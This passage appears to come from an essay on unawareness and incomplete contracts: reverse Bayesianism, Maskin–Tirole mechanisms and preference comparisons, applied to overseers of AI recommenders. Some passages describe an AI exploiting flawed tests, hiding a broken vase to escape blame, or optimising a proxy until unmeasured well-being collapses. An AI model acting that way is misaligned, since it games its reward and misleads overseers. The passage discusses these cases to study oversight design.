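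The model also allows two people to be unaware of different things. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, a firm's owner knows that a lawsuit is possible but has not thought of a certain innovation, while a potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not of the lawsuit. An overseer and an AI system could differ in the same way, with the overseer aware of community and the system aware of patterns in the clicks that no person has noticed. Their shared vocabulary would be the richest one that both can express. The example has only two facts, so the owner and the buyer share only the blank state, which describes neither.

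The modeller still has to write down the richest vocabulary. The table includes well-being because its author had thought of it. Each of n yes-or-no facts can be true, false or absent, so the full lattice has 3ⁿ states, and the modeller must know all n facts. The designers could use such a model to describe what a colleague has overlooked, or what they themselves overlooked last year, but not the specific thing they are overlooking now.

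Theories of unawareness can represent the suspicion that something is missing. In Fritz and Lederman's four-state model, the agent knows that it is unaware of something, although there is no particular event that it knows it is unaware of. But an overseer deciding how cautiously a system should act also needs to know how likely the missing thing is to matter, and how much.

### Beliefs when the list of possibilities grows

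Ordinary Bayesian learning can only shorten a list of possibilities. New evidence rules some out, and the rest take up their probability. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) propose a rule for the opposite case, where a possibility is added to the list.

One of their examples is Columbus, who could not have counted the discovery of a new continent among the possible outcomes of his voyage. Suppose he gave probability 0.6 to reaching India and 0.4 to turning back. Someone then suggests that he might land on an unknown continent, and he gives this a probability of 0.2. Under *reverse Bayesianism*, the ratios between the old probabilities stay the same, so he multiplies each by 1 − 0.2. India falls to 0.48 and turning back to 0.32, which keeps India one and a half times as likely as turning back.

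Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. The main one is that the discovery doesn't change a person's preference between two bets that pay the same in all the new states. It also doesn't change their preferences among lotteries over the old outcomes.

The rule fixes the ratio of 0.6 to 0.4 but not the 0.2 that Columbus gave the continent. Had he given it 0.5, the other two probabilities would have become 0.3 and 0.2, which also fits the rule. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not supply people's starting probabilities either. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it does not help an overseer decide how much weight a newly discovered possibility deserves.

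In Karni and Vierø's model, a state specifies the outcome of every available action, so discovering a new outcome adds states, while discovering a new action splits the existing ones. Two actions and two outcomes give 2² = 4 states. A third outcome raises the number to 3² = 9, including the original four. A third action instead raises it to 2³ = 8, because the new action could have either outcome in each original state. When states split, the ratio rule keeps the total probability of each old state unchanged. In Schipper's example, a person gives p a probability of 2/3 and then thinks of q. The new probabilities might be 3/6 for p with q and 1/6 for p without it, but many other divisions would also add up to 2/3.

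A newly noticed attribute usually splits possibilities that the overseer had already considered. Well-being, for example, was high or low all along, whether visits rose or fell. If the designers gave a rise in visits a probability of 0.6, the rule keeps that total but allows any division of it between a rise with high well-being and a rise with low well-being. The rule therefore does not determine how often a rise comes with low well-being, which is what the designers most need to know.

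The discovery also splits the outcomes that the designers value. Suppose they valued a rise at 10 and a fall at 4, but then realise that a rise is worth 10 with high well-being and 0 with low, and that 70 per cent of rises would bring low well-being. A rise is now worth 3 on average, so if a fall is still worth 4, they should prefer the fall. Karni and Vierø's main theorems cover new outcomes, new actions and new links between them, but an old outcome always keeps its old value. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the theory so that discovering a new outcome can rule out states that once seemed possible. If the designers used this version to replace both old outcomes with more detailed ones, no old states would survive, so there would be no probability ratios left to preserve.

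### Objections to keeping the old ratios

Even for a genuinely new outcome, the old ratios may be wrong. A continent that blocks the way to India should presumably take most of its 0.2 probability from reaching India and little from turning back. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, by Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, develops this kind of objection. In one case, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner was supposed to be working late. You conclude that the two are having an affair and are not simply close friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you, which had not occurred to you. This would explain the visit innocently, so an affair should now seem less likely compared with friendship. A Stockholm University seminar summary reports their conclusion that the ratio rule "is not generally fitting" and that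 a more restricted principle should replace it.

Anna Mahtani's counterexamples show that the rule can conflict with itself. In one, you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob. You then realise that there might be a second tenant. Under the rule, the landlord and Bob must stay equally likely. But "the landlord" and "a tenant" were also equally likely, so they must stay that way too. Bob is then exactly as likely to be the singer as "a tenant" is, which leaves no chance that the second tenant is singing.

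The conflict arises because "Bob" and "a tenant" picked out the same possibility until you thought of someone else. Proxies can cause the same problem. Designers may have used "more visits" and "happier users" interchangeably for years, and when the two diverge, they have to decide which one their old beliefs were about. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, therefore has people first work out how the new set of possibilities relates to the old one, and only then extend their probabilities to it. The first stage resembles the chemist's decision about what to count as carbon after the discovery of the nucleus, and the ratio rule doesn't help with it.

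Schipper asks why anyone should trust the old ratios after learning that the list behind them was incomplete. He imagines a person who is unsure which set of probabilities to use and acts on the one that seems most likely to be right. She gives one set a 90 per cent chance and another 10 per cent, then becomes aware of something new. The first set can be extended to include it in ten equally plausible ways, so each extension gets 9 per cent. The second can be extended in only one way, which keeps the full 10 per cent. She therefore switches to the second set and appears to have abandoned her old ratios. She switches only because she picks a single set, and someone who averaged over all of them would not change course so abruptly. Schipper still expects the rule to be useful, mainly for discoveries that are not *transformative* in L. A. Paul's sense, but discovering a new value may well be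 transformative.

### A probability and a utility for "none of the above"

Reverse Bayesianism describes people who never expect another surprise, however many they have had. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds a *catch-all*, an outcome x that means "none of the above". It can stand for one unknown outcome, many, or none.

The paper's example is a choice between two medications, one long in use and one newly approved. Each can succeed, fail or lead to x, an outcome nobody has imagined, perhaps a side effect. This gives 3² = 9 states, four of which contain no x and can therefore be fully described. If a person's choices satisfy the paper's axioms, the theory assigns a probability to each of the nine states and a utility to x. That utility is low if the person fears the unknown and high if the unknown excites them.

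Suppose success has a utility of 1 and failure 0. The old medication succeeds 60 per cent of the time and has no unknown effects. The new one succeeds 70 per cent of the time, fails 20 per cent of the time and has an unknown effect, x, the remaining 10 per cent of the time. The old medication's expected utility is 0.6, and the new one's is 0.7 + 0.1u, where u is the utility of x. A patient should refuse the new one only if u is below −1, which means that x seems worse than failure by more than success is better than failure. A patient might therefore bet that the new medication is likelier to succeed and still take the old one. Karni and Vierø treat this kind of pattern as evidence that a person is aware of their own unawareness.

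After a discovery, the ratio rule applies separately to the states that were fully describable and to those that were not. The total probability of the second group can fall or rise. When explorers found an unknown part of the Earth, less remained to be found. The discoveries of atoms and of the structure of DNA answered some questions but also suggested that people knew less than they had thought. Karni and Vierø's theory allows both reactions but favours neither. An overseer who has just found one missing value therefore cannot use the theory to decide how strongly to suspect that there are others.

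The catch-all represents a person's attitude to the unknown with a single utility, whichever action they take. Actions can differ in how likely they are to lead to an unknown consequence, but not in how good or bad that consequence would be. An unknown side effect of a tablet that the patient can stop taking therefore counts the same as an unknown effect of an operation. Simon Grant and John Quiggin's alternative, which Karni and Vierø describe, separates good surprises from bad ones. However, it ranks every action that could lead to a bad surprise below every action that could not, which would rule out almost anything new.

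The catch-all also requires people to notice when an unlisted outcome has occurred. Karni and Vierø allow only bets that someone could settle afterwards, so a person can be promised "whatever new outcome turns up" only in states where one does turn up. People would notice a strange side effect. They may not notice a slow decline in well-being, because the designers would look at the site, see that visits had risen, and record an outcome already on their list. The catch-all therefore doesn't cover missing values whose effects never surprise anyone.

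### Wrong models that nothing contradicts

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study what happens when people act on a mistaken model of cause and effect and learn from the results. They call beliefs and an action a *steady state* if the action is best given the beliefs and its results never change them.

In one example, a colonial governor in India offers a bounty for dead cobras. He has not considered that people might breed snakes to collect it. In his model the bounty improves the outcome from −2 to −1, but the true result is −5 because the bred snakes escape. He cannot explain this with his model, so he abandons the model and withdraws the bounty. In the other example, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual every morning because its members believe the sun would not rise without it. The sun rises every day, as their model predicts, so they could discover their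 mistake only by skipping the ritual, which their belief gives them every reason not to do.

If the recommender's designers track only revenue, engagement and diversity, they are in the same position as the tribe. Their model makes no predictions about well-being, so a decline in well-being would not contradict it.

Halpern and colleagues show that behaviour always settles into a steady state if chance plays no part and people start with a set of models that includes the true one, because each change of belief rules out at least one of finitely many models. If chance is involved, behaviour may never settle. Suppose two actions each succeed half the time, but a person believes that one succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, and is unsure which is which. Whichever action she repeats succeeds half the time, so she concludes that the other is better and switches. She keeps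 switching forever, because any run of results is possible under both of her models and so can never rule out either model. An overseer who keeps revising a proxy could likewise keep switching between two wrong versions.

Halpern and colleagues then let the agent suspect that its beliefs are incomplete. Each action a has a probability ξ(a) of revealing something that the agent cannot foresee, and such a discovery has a value v*. The value of the action is

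ξ(a) · v* + (1 − ξ(a)) · (its expected value under the agent's current beliefs)

where both values include later benefits. The agent does not have to imagine what it would discover.

This suspicion may not be enough to end a steady state. In the tribe's model, a day with the ritual is worth 9 and a day without it is worth 0. Suppose each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Performing the ritual forever is then worth 9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 90. Skipping it once and then resuming is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81 if nothing surprising happens. Suppose also that the sun in fact rises without the ritual and a day without it is worth 10, so discovering this is worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100. Even if the tribe values the discovery correctly, with v* = 100, skipping the ritual is worthwhile only if 100ξ + 81(1 − ξ) is more than 90. The tribe would have to put the chance of a surprise, ξ, above 47 per cent,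 which is unlikely for people whose model has never failed.

Halpern and colleagues note that the unknown becomes attractive only when the known options look poor. Designers therefore have the least reason to experiment when all their metrics are improving.

### A learning system that meets unknown states

*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies growing awareness to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The system starts aware of only some of the states it could reach, and it estimates the future reward available from each state it knows of. Sometimes an action takes it to a state it did not know existed.

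The agent has no information about the new state, so its first estimate is the average of its estimates for the states it already knows. It then improves this estimate through experience, as it does for any other state. Each *episode* lasts a fixed number of steps, after which the agent returns to where it started.

Zhu and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, which is how much less total reward the system earns than one that follows the best policy from the start. They prove that, with high probability, regret over T episodes grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. For example, the average over a million episodes is about a tenth of the average over 10,000. The best methods for systems that know every state from the beginning achieve the same rate.

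One of the two strong assumptions behind the result is that every action has some minimum chance of leading from any state to any other, which would not hold for a tribe that never skips its ritual. With 10,000 episodes of ten steps each and a permitted failure rate of 5 per cent, the formula puts this minimum chance at about 0.4 per cent. The system will then almost certainly reach any given state within √T episodes, here 100, whatever it does.

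The other is the *homeland condition*, that with high probability no undiscovered state is worth more than the average known one. The learning method needs estimates that err on the high side, so that the system does not dismiss a state before trying it. Under the homeland condition, the average value of the known states is high enough to use as the starting estimate for a new one. Zhu and colleagues call this starting value noninformative, but it is safe only because of their assumption about the undiscovered states.

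The system is unaware of some states it might reach, but not of what counts as reward, which it receives in every state. If the recommender reached a state with low well-being and high revenue, an incomplete proxy would reward it, and it would learn to return. The method can therefore discover every state and still miss an attribute that the reward omits. The system also returns to the start after each episode, so no mistake is permanent, whereas the breakup of a community would be.

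### Where the catch-all's numbers could come from

An overseer who wants to use a catch-all needs a probability and a utility for it. One option is to define both from the overseer's own choices, as Karni and Vierø do. For the probability, the overseer chooses between a bet that pays a prize if something outside the list happens and a lottery for the same prize. If they are indifferent when the lottery has a 15 per cent chance of winning, the catch-all has a probability of 0.15. For the utility, the overseer imagines that something new has turned up and chooses between that outcome, whatever it is, and a lottery between the best and worst known outcomes. If they are indifferent when the best outcome has a 30 per cent chance, the new outcome has a utility of 0.3 on a scale from 0 for the worst known outcome to 1 for the best. If they consider the new outcome worse than anything known, the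 lottery has to be slightly different. These choices reveal the overseer's attitude to the unknown but do not show whether it is justified.

Past discoveries could supply a better-founded probability. Schipper compares growing awareness to drawing balls from an urn without knowing what colours it contains, a problem that biologists face when they sample new species. In one family of rules, which the probabilist Jim Pitman studied, the chance that the next draw is a new colour is

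(θ + αk) ÷ (θ + n)

where n is the number of draws so far, k is the number of colours seen, θ is a positive number and α lies between 0 and 1. An overseer could treat each complaint about a system as a draw and the attribute behind it as the colour. Suppose θ is 2 and α is 0.5. If 18 complaints led back to 3 attributes, the chance that the next one involves a new attribute is 3.5 ÷ 20, or 17.5 per cent. If they led back to 10 attributes, it is 7 ÷ 20, or 35 per cent. Unlike Karni and Vierø's theory, such a rule does tell the overseer how much each discovery should increase their suspicion. But θ and α have to come from somewhere, perhaps from the history of similar systems. Like the Good–Turing estimate, the rule also counts only attributes that people eventually identify.

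The utility is harder to estimate. Halpern and colleagues describe v* as the agent's best guess and propose no way to estimate it. An overseer could look at the attributes added in earlier revisions and average the harm each omission had done before it was corrected. This average would leave out losses that nobody noticed. It would also depend on how strongly earlier systems optimised their proxies, and a more capable system may do more harm to whatever its proxy omits.

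The average of what is already known, which Zhu and colleagues use for a new state, is also an unsafe default for a missing attribute. In the recommender example, well-being was at 7 before the system began to optimise, and the other three attributes averaged less than 4. An overseer who assumed that some unknown attribute would stay at the average of the known ones would have been too pessimistic about well-being at the start, and far too optimistic once the system had driven it to zero.

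## Rewarding outcomes that nobody can describe in advance

With a catch-all term, an overseer has to assign numbers in advance to outcomes that nobody has thought of. The overseer could instead wait until an outcome occurs and reward it according to how good it is. Economists have studied this idea closely, because buyers and sellers often have to sign a contract before they know what they will want from each other.

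Hart's (2017) Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities and the contract does not cover them all. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to produce, and the contract permits it. The plant has no good alternative supplier, so the mine can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal. In this example, the contract is the proxy, and ash content is an attribute it does not mention.

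*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) presents an *irrelevance theorem* about people who cannot describe the possible future states of the world but can assign probabilities to their own future payoffs, meaning how well off they might end up. According to the theorem, under fairly general conditions, such people can write a contract that serves them as well as if they could describe the states.

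### Contracts written in payoffs

Maskin and Tirole propose writing the contract in terms of payoffs and filling in the physical details later. Suppose the plant and the mine cannot describe the kinds of coal they will have to choose between, but they expect one kind to be worth 100 to the plant and cost the mine 30, and another to be worth 60 and cost 20. The first brings a total gain of 70 and the second only 40, so they agree on "the kind worth 100". When the time comes, this turns out to be low-ash coal. But someone has to report which kind that is, and the mine would save 10 by passing off the cheaper kind as the better one. The contract therefore needs a procedure that makes telling the truth more profitable than lying.

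Maskin and Tirole mention a simple procedure for a special case. Suppose the right good will be worth 100 to the buyer and any other good nothing. Once the facts are known, the seller describes a good, and the buyer either accepts it and pays 100 or rejects it and pays nothing. The seller can therefore earn money only by offering the right good. The buyer doesn't have to describe that good in advance, as long as they can recognise it when the seller offers it.

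This procedure works because the parties know in advance what the right good will be worth. If its value depends on the seller's effort, they also have to establish that value afterwards, and the buyer has a reason to understate it.

### Announcing and challenging

*On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) sets out a mechanism for this harder case. The following version uses new numbers. A producer will make one unit of a good for a buyer. If the producer spends 20 on research, the good will be worth 100 to the buyer instead of 60. If the buyer spends 5 developing a part for the producer to use, the good will cost 30 to make instead of 50. Both sums are worth spending. Afterwards both parties know the value and the cost, but a court can observe neither.

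Under the contract, the buyer announces the value, the producer announces the cost, and the price is the sum of the two minus 60. The table shows what happens if both are honest.

| Who spends | Value | Cost | Price | Producer's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 30 | 70 | 20 | 25 |
| Buyer only | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 25 |
| Producer only | 100 | 50 | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| Neither | 60 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 10 |

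Each party does better by spending, whatever the other does, because the price passes on to each the full benefit of their own investment.

The buyer and the producer are both tempted to lie. If the good is worth 100, the buyer can announce a value of 60 and pay 40 less. The contract therefore lets the producer challenge the announcement.

1. The producer challenges, and the buyer pays the producer a fine of 200.
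2. The producer offers the buyer a choice between the good at a price of 80 and no deal.
3. If the buyer takes the good, the challenge succeeds, because nobody would pay 80 for something worth 60.
4. If the buyer refuses, the challenge fails. No trade takes place, and the producer pays 400 to a third party.

A buyer who has lied will take the good, because they have already paid the fine and they gain 20 by paying 80 for something worth 100. The producer therefore expects a challenge to succeed and bring in 280, compared with a price of 30 if the lie stands. The buyer can foresee this and so announces the true value, 100.

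If the good is worth 60, an honest buyer will refuse to pay 80. The producer would collect 200 and then have to pay 400, so challenging an honest buyer loses money. The buyer can test the producer's announcement in the same way. If the producer claims a cost of 50, the buyer can offer 40 for the good. A producer whose true cost is 30 will accept, and one whose cost is 50 will refuse.

The contract never describes the good, but the mechanism has other requirements. The parties must foresee the possible payoffs to set the price formula and the fines and to decide how much to spend. Afterwards, both must know the actual value and cost. The court must be able to check that the producer delivered the right good, even though it cannot tell what the good is worth. The fines must be large enough to deter, and unless the parties are averse to risk, they must be unable to cancel the fines by agreement.

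Even then, being unable to describe something in advance can matter. In one of Maskin and Tirole's examples, a worker makes a widget of high or low quality. The widget is blue if the worker tried hard and red if not, and its colour affects nobody's payoff. A contract that mentioned colour could tie pay directly to effort. If nobody foresees the colours, pay has to depend on quality, so a hard worker can lose money through bad luck. A contract written in terms of payoffs can't fix this, because it can't distinguish widgets that differ only in colour.

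### Objections from economists

The main dispute was over the requirement about cancelling fines. *Complexity and Renegotiation* (Segal, 1999) studies a buyer and seller who cannot prevent themselves from renegotiating, when only one of n possible trades will turn out to be efficient. As n grows, the advantage of the best contract they can write in advance over no contract shrinks to zero. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (Hart and Moore, 1999) reaches a similar result in reply to Maskin and Tirole.

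With the numbers above, renegotiation removes the producer's incentive to challenge a lying buyer. Suppose the buyer has paid the fine of 200 and now refuses the good at 80. The producer owes 400 to a third party, but both the buyer and the producer would rather keep the money between them. If they agree to split it, the producer pays the buyer 200. The buyer then gets 200 by refusing and only 20 by accepting, so the buyer refuses and recovers the whole fine. The producer gains nothing from a justified challenge.

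Maskin responds by replacing the payment of 400 with a coin toss. On heads the producer pays the buyer a large sum, and on tails the buyer pays the producer the same sum. The average payment is zero, so a buyer who is indifferent to risk gains nothing by making a justified challenge fail. A producer who dislikes risk still fears the toss. For example, if the producer's utility from wealth w is −e^(−w/1000), a toss for 955 is as bad as a certain loss of 400. The two might agree to cancel the toss, but if the stakes are high enough, a producer who has challenged falsely will have to pay the buyer a lot for that agreement.

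Maskin and Tirole also think rational people may be able to rule out renegotiation. The contract could let either party collect a large penalty by producing evidence of a second, secret agreement, which would give each a reason to reveal it. *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments* finds that a simple contract can work even with renegotiation, as long as the bargaining has no fixed end. One party sets the terms of trade, and the other has a permanent option to trade on those terms. Hart, who helped to produce the negative results, says he is not very comfortable with the assumptions those results need: indifference to risk, no third parties, and renegotiation that is always possible.

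A more serious objection here concerns what the parties know. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) considers a buyer and a seller who each have a slightly unreliable impression of whether a good is high or low quality. When their impressions conflict, the buyer's is much more likely to be right. Suppose that high and low quality are equally likely and that both impressions are correct about 99 per cent of the time. By the paper's formula, a seller who saw high quality but learns that the buyer saw low quality should be 99.5 per cent sure that the quality is low.

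If buyers were always honest, an announcement of "low" would convince the seller that her own impression was wrong, and she would not challenge it. But then a buyer who had seen high quality could safely announce "low", so buyers will not always be honest. Even a tiny doubt makes the scheme fail, because the seller treats the announcement as evidence.

The mechanism has also done badly with real people. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014), in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, tested a version of it in the laboratory. Buyers often understated the value by a small amount. When challenged, they rejected the seller's offer about 80 per cent of the time, although accepting would have earned them more. Fehr and colleagues attribute this mainly to retaliation, since a buyer who has just paid a large fine can make the seller pay one too by rejecting the offer. Sellers anticipated this and let small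 lies pass. With smaller fines, buyers still rejected 65 per cent of offers after small lies, and only 36 per cent of pairs kept the mechanism when they could opt out.

*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017) reported another experiment, in which many people lied even when both sides knew the value exactly. *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) later used a theory of retaliation to redesign the mechanism and achieved high rates of truth-telling.

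Writing eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's paper, Hart knows of no contract that uses such a mechanism, and he concludes that people are not fully rational. Maskin never presented his contract as realistic. He also concedes that it may be too much to expect people to forecast their future payoffs, which is the one thing the theorem requires of them.

### Whether an overseer can use the scheme

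Most of this machinery deals with a conflict over money, and an overseer has no such conflict with the system it trains. A buyer understates the value of a good to pay less for it. Reward in training is only a number, and the overseer gives up nothing by making it higher, so it has no such motive to lie. Nor does anyone gain from cancelling a penalty of 400 points, because nobody else would have received the points.

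An overseer is again tempted to renegotiate when a penalty would also hurt the overseer. The recommender's designers might threaten to switch the site off if it harms the community, then relent because the site earns so much. Maskin's coin toss would not help them, since a system that maximises its average reward is indifferent to a fair toss.

Penalties also have to affect behaviour. During training, the system is adjusted in response to a low score. Once it has stopped learning, a low score no longer affects its behaviour, so the overseer has to rely on earlier training having taught it to avoid outcomes that would score badly.

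An overseer who scores outcomes afterwards needs less foresight than the parties to a contract, because the overseer doesn't have to assign a value to each possible payoff in advance. But the overseer still has to choose a scale. If the scale runs from 0 to 10 and was chosen with ordinary results in mind, a disappointing month and the collapse of the community may both score 0, and the system will have no reason to prefer the disappointing month. The overseer also has to judge some outcomes before they happen, because nobody can break up a community just to find out how bad that would be.

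The court in Maskin's example can check which good the producer delivered, but an overseer often sees only a report or a picture of the outcome. In ARC's vault, an overseer who scored what the camera showed would give full marks to a convincing fake video, even if their opinion of diamonds were entirely correct.

Suppose a coding system writes two equally good programs, one by honest work and the other by exploiting a flaw in the tests in a way that happened to do no harm. The only difference is a line in the system's logs. An overseer who rewards only outcomes will reward both equally, and one who never thought to check the logs cannot tell them apart.

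Whether the scheme can protect an unnamed value depends on the remaining condition, that the parties know their payoffs afterwards. A diner who lets the chef choose the meal may be unable to say what makes a dish good, but can still tell after eating whether it was. Similarly, an overseer who reliably senses that the site has got worse can give it a lower score without having a word for well-being. But the overseer may not sense every kind of loss, just as a diner cannot taste every kind of contamination.

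A partial feeling for a value can help a lot. Suppose the recommender's overseer scores the whole site, and the score fully reflects revenue, engagement and diversity but only some share of well-being. The table shows the outcome if a system maximised this score under the same resource limits as before. The site started with well-being at 7 and a utility of 18.

| Share of well-being the overseer feels | Final well-being | Final utility |
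|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 17.3 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 17.9 |
| 25% | 1.4 | 18.6 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 19.4 |
| All | 5 | 20 |

An overseer who feels more than about 13 per cent of well-being leaves the site better off than it started, without naming what they feel. This assumes that they always feel the same share. If they feel nothing until well-being is very low, the system will push well-being down until they begin to notice.

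If the overseer feels none of the loss, allowing challenges would not reveal it. Suppose a second system objects that the new site is worse, and the overseer has to choose between it and the old one. To the overseer, the old site seems to be worth 11 and the new one 17.3, so they choose the new one and the objection fails. The test in Maskin's mechanism shows what the buyer believes the good is worth. This is enough for a contract because the theorem assumes the buyer is right.

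### Training on comparisons of whole outcomes

AI developers already use a practical counterpart of a contract written in payoffs. They show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better overall. A network then learns to give each answer a score r, and the developers train the system to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

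P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

so a lead of one point means that people prefer the answer 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of two points means 88 per cent. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with a single score for the whole answer in place of separate weights for listed features. Nobody has to supply a list of attributes, and a quality that people feel but cannot name can raise or lower the score.

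The method differs from Maskin's contract, in which the buyer judges the good that the producer actually delivers. The network has to predict how people would judge answers that nobody has compared, using only what it can represent. Suppose users would choose the friendlier of two otherwise identical sites 70 per cent of the time, but the network cannot tell the two apart. It will give them equal scores and predict 50 per cent, and the users' real preference will look like noise. The ontology gap therefore remains, and it is harder to notice because nobody has tried and failed to define a term.

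In the 2026 study of medical rubrics, the judges mostly preferred the untrained model only when they had no rubric, which suggests that their overall judgements reflected losses the rubric did not cover. This is the most direct evidence for comparing outputs as a whole, although language models acting as judges may share blind spots that people do not have.

Overall judgements are less consistent than the weights people give to listed criteria, as Zhang, Wang and Chen found when researchers rated the same ideas twice. If the errors were independent, averaging three overall ratings would raise the reliability from 0.59 to about 0.81. But averaging doesn't correct errors that everyone shares, such as a weakness for flattery or a failure to notice a loss.

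Comparisons also show which answer is better, but not whether either is good. In the public votes that Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied, people were rejecting both answers more often, and a developer who had recorded only the winners would have missed this. Letting people reject both answers, or compare a new answer with a fixed old one, would recover some of this information.

An overseer can use each method to check the other. If a system's score on the listed criteria rises while people increasingly prefer its older answers overall, the overseer has reason to suspect that the list is missing an attribute, and to stop training even if nobody can name it yet. But the overseer should not automatically trust the overall preference, since people may prefer the older answers because they were more flattering.

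### Terms that nobody wrote down

Maskin's contract works without a description of the good because the parties settle the details later. Ordinary contracts cope with gaps in another way, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate with a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. The robot learned the task in an empty room. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward does not cover vases.

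A human worker paid by the box would walk around the vase, even if the contract did not mention vases either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that law and custom add *implied terms* to the written agreement, including a penalty for breaking the employer's property. A worker who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. Courts can supply such terms, but most disputes never reach them. *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts* notes that people often choose simple contracts and rely on reputation, repeated dealings and norms of reciprocity to make them work.

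Programming a rule about vases into the robot would not reproduce this. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, in which case nobody would mind if the robot broke the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would hinder their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think writing a community's norms into a system is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want the system to be able to predict, as the worker can, what the community would condemn in each situation.

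To do this, a system would have to notice that its reward does not settle what to do about the vase, predict how people would judge the act in that setting, and give that prediction weight in its choices. Language models have a good deal of material for such predictions, because they have learned from a vast amount of human argument about right and wrong. People give such predictions weight partly through guilt and shame. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system could instead count a loss whenever it predicts that a human community would judge an act wrongful.

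If the system predicts whether people will actually condemn an act, it can avoid the loss by hiding the broken vase. Hiding the vase gains it nothing if it instead predicts what people would say with all the facts. The second prediction is harder to train because people can give reliable verdicts only on cases they understand. ARC's reporter is hard to train for the same reason.

Custom is most useful when the overseer forgot to mention a value that the community knows well. It can also help when an overseer lacks a word that others have. For instance, a recommender's designers might never have heard of solastalgia, but a system that had read about it could still predict that people would object to losing a familiar place.

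When a value is new to everyone, there is no settled customary judgment to predict. Courts and communities can extend an old term to a new case. Some of the first women to sue over sexual demands at work, for example, relied on the law against discrimination. General duties also leave room for new cases, such as the duty of good faith that courts in many countries expect of parties to a contract, which does not list the wrongs it covers. But someone has to feel the wrong and bring the case, and the first judges may not recognize the wrong, as most courts did not in the early cases over sexual demands.

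Existing custom can also count against a new value. A system that perfectly predicted official judgements in 1974, when Carmita Wood left Cornell, would have found little fault with the professor who drove her out. By 1986 the same method would have given a different answer, because the women who complained had changed those judgements.

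## Acting cautiously when some values have no name

When a value has no name yet, an overseer can still try not to destroy it before someone names it. People do something similar when they keep old papers without knowing which ones they might need. Economists and AI researchers have developed formal versions of this approach. None of them requires a description of the value, but each requires some other knowledge.

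### Keeping options open

Wanting to keep options open can be a sign that someone expects surprises they cannot name. The economist David Kreps built a theory on this idea. In a passage that Dekel and colleagues quote, he proposes asking people how much flexibility they want to preserve. Those who know that unforeseen things may happen will want to keep "some ability to adapt to those events".

Ordinary uncertainty also makes people want flexibility, so Kreps first lets them plan for everything they can foresee. Someone who only wonders whether it will rain can decide now to carry an umbrella if it does and sunglasses if it doesn't. Someone who still wants a choice of things to carry on rainy days must expect something the plan doesn't cover.

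Kreps calls a set of options a *menu*. He proves that if a person's preferences among menus meet certain conditions, they behave as if they had a list of imagined future tastes. Let U(b, θ) be the value of option b under taste θ. The value of a menu m is then the sum, over all the imagined tastes, of its best item under each:

V(m) = Σ_θ max_{b in m} U(b, θ)

The person has to choose a menu now, but will learn their taste before choosing from it. Adding an option never makes the menu worse, but makes it better only if that option would be the best one under at least one taste the person imagines having. Suppose the recommender's designers prefer the new version of their site in every circumstance they can describe, yet pay to keep the old one working. We can infer that they think they might want it back, without their having to say why.

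People's choices do not reveal which tastes they imagine. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, a person chooses among menus made from three items, c, d and e, and cares only about how many items a menu has. A list of tastes 1 to 3 explains these choices, and so does a list of tastes 4 to 6.

| Item | Taste 1 | Taste 2 | Taste 3 | Taste 4 | Taste 5 | Taste 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
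| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| e | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With tastes 1 to 3, menus of one, two and three items are worth 1, 2 and 3. With tastes 4 to 6 they are worth 3, 5 and 6, and with all six tastes, 4, 7 and 9. Longer menus are worth more under all three lists of tastes, so the person's choices fit each of them. A longer list is therefore not evidence of a greater fear of surprises.

Later theorists narrowed the possibilities by adding lotteries. Suppose the person compares the menu of c and d with a menu that contains c and a coin toss between d and e. With tastes 1 to 3, both menus are worth 2. With tastes 4 to 6, the first is worth 5 and the second 4.5. Dekel and colleagues proved that such choices determine a single list of tastes if the person values a lottery at the average of its prizes under each taste.

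Even then, the theory cannot separate how likely a taste is from how strongly the person would feel about it, since doubling either has the same effect on the sum. This doesn't affect predictions of what the person will choose, but it is a problem for an overseer who wants to check the wish for flexibility against experience. Past surprises are evidence of how often surprises happen, and the theory gives no separate probability to compare with that frequency.

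### What waiting is worth

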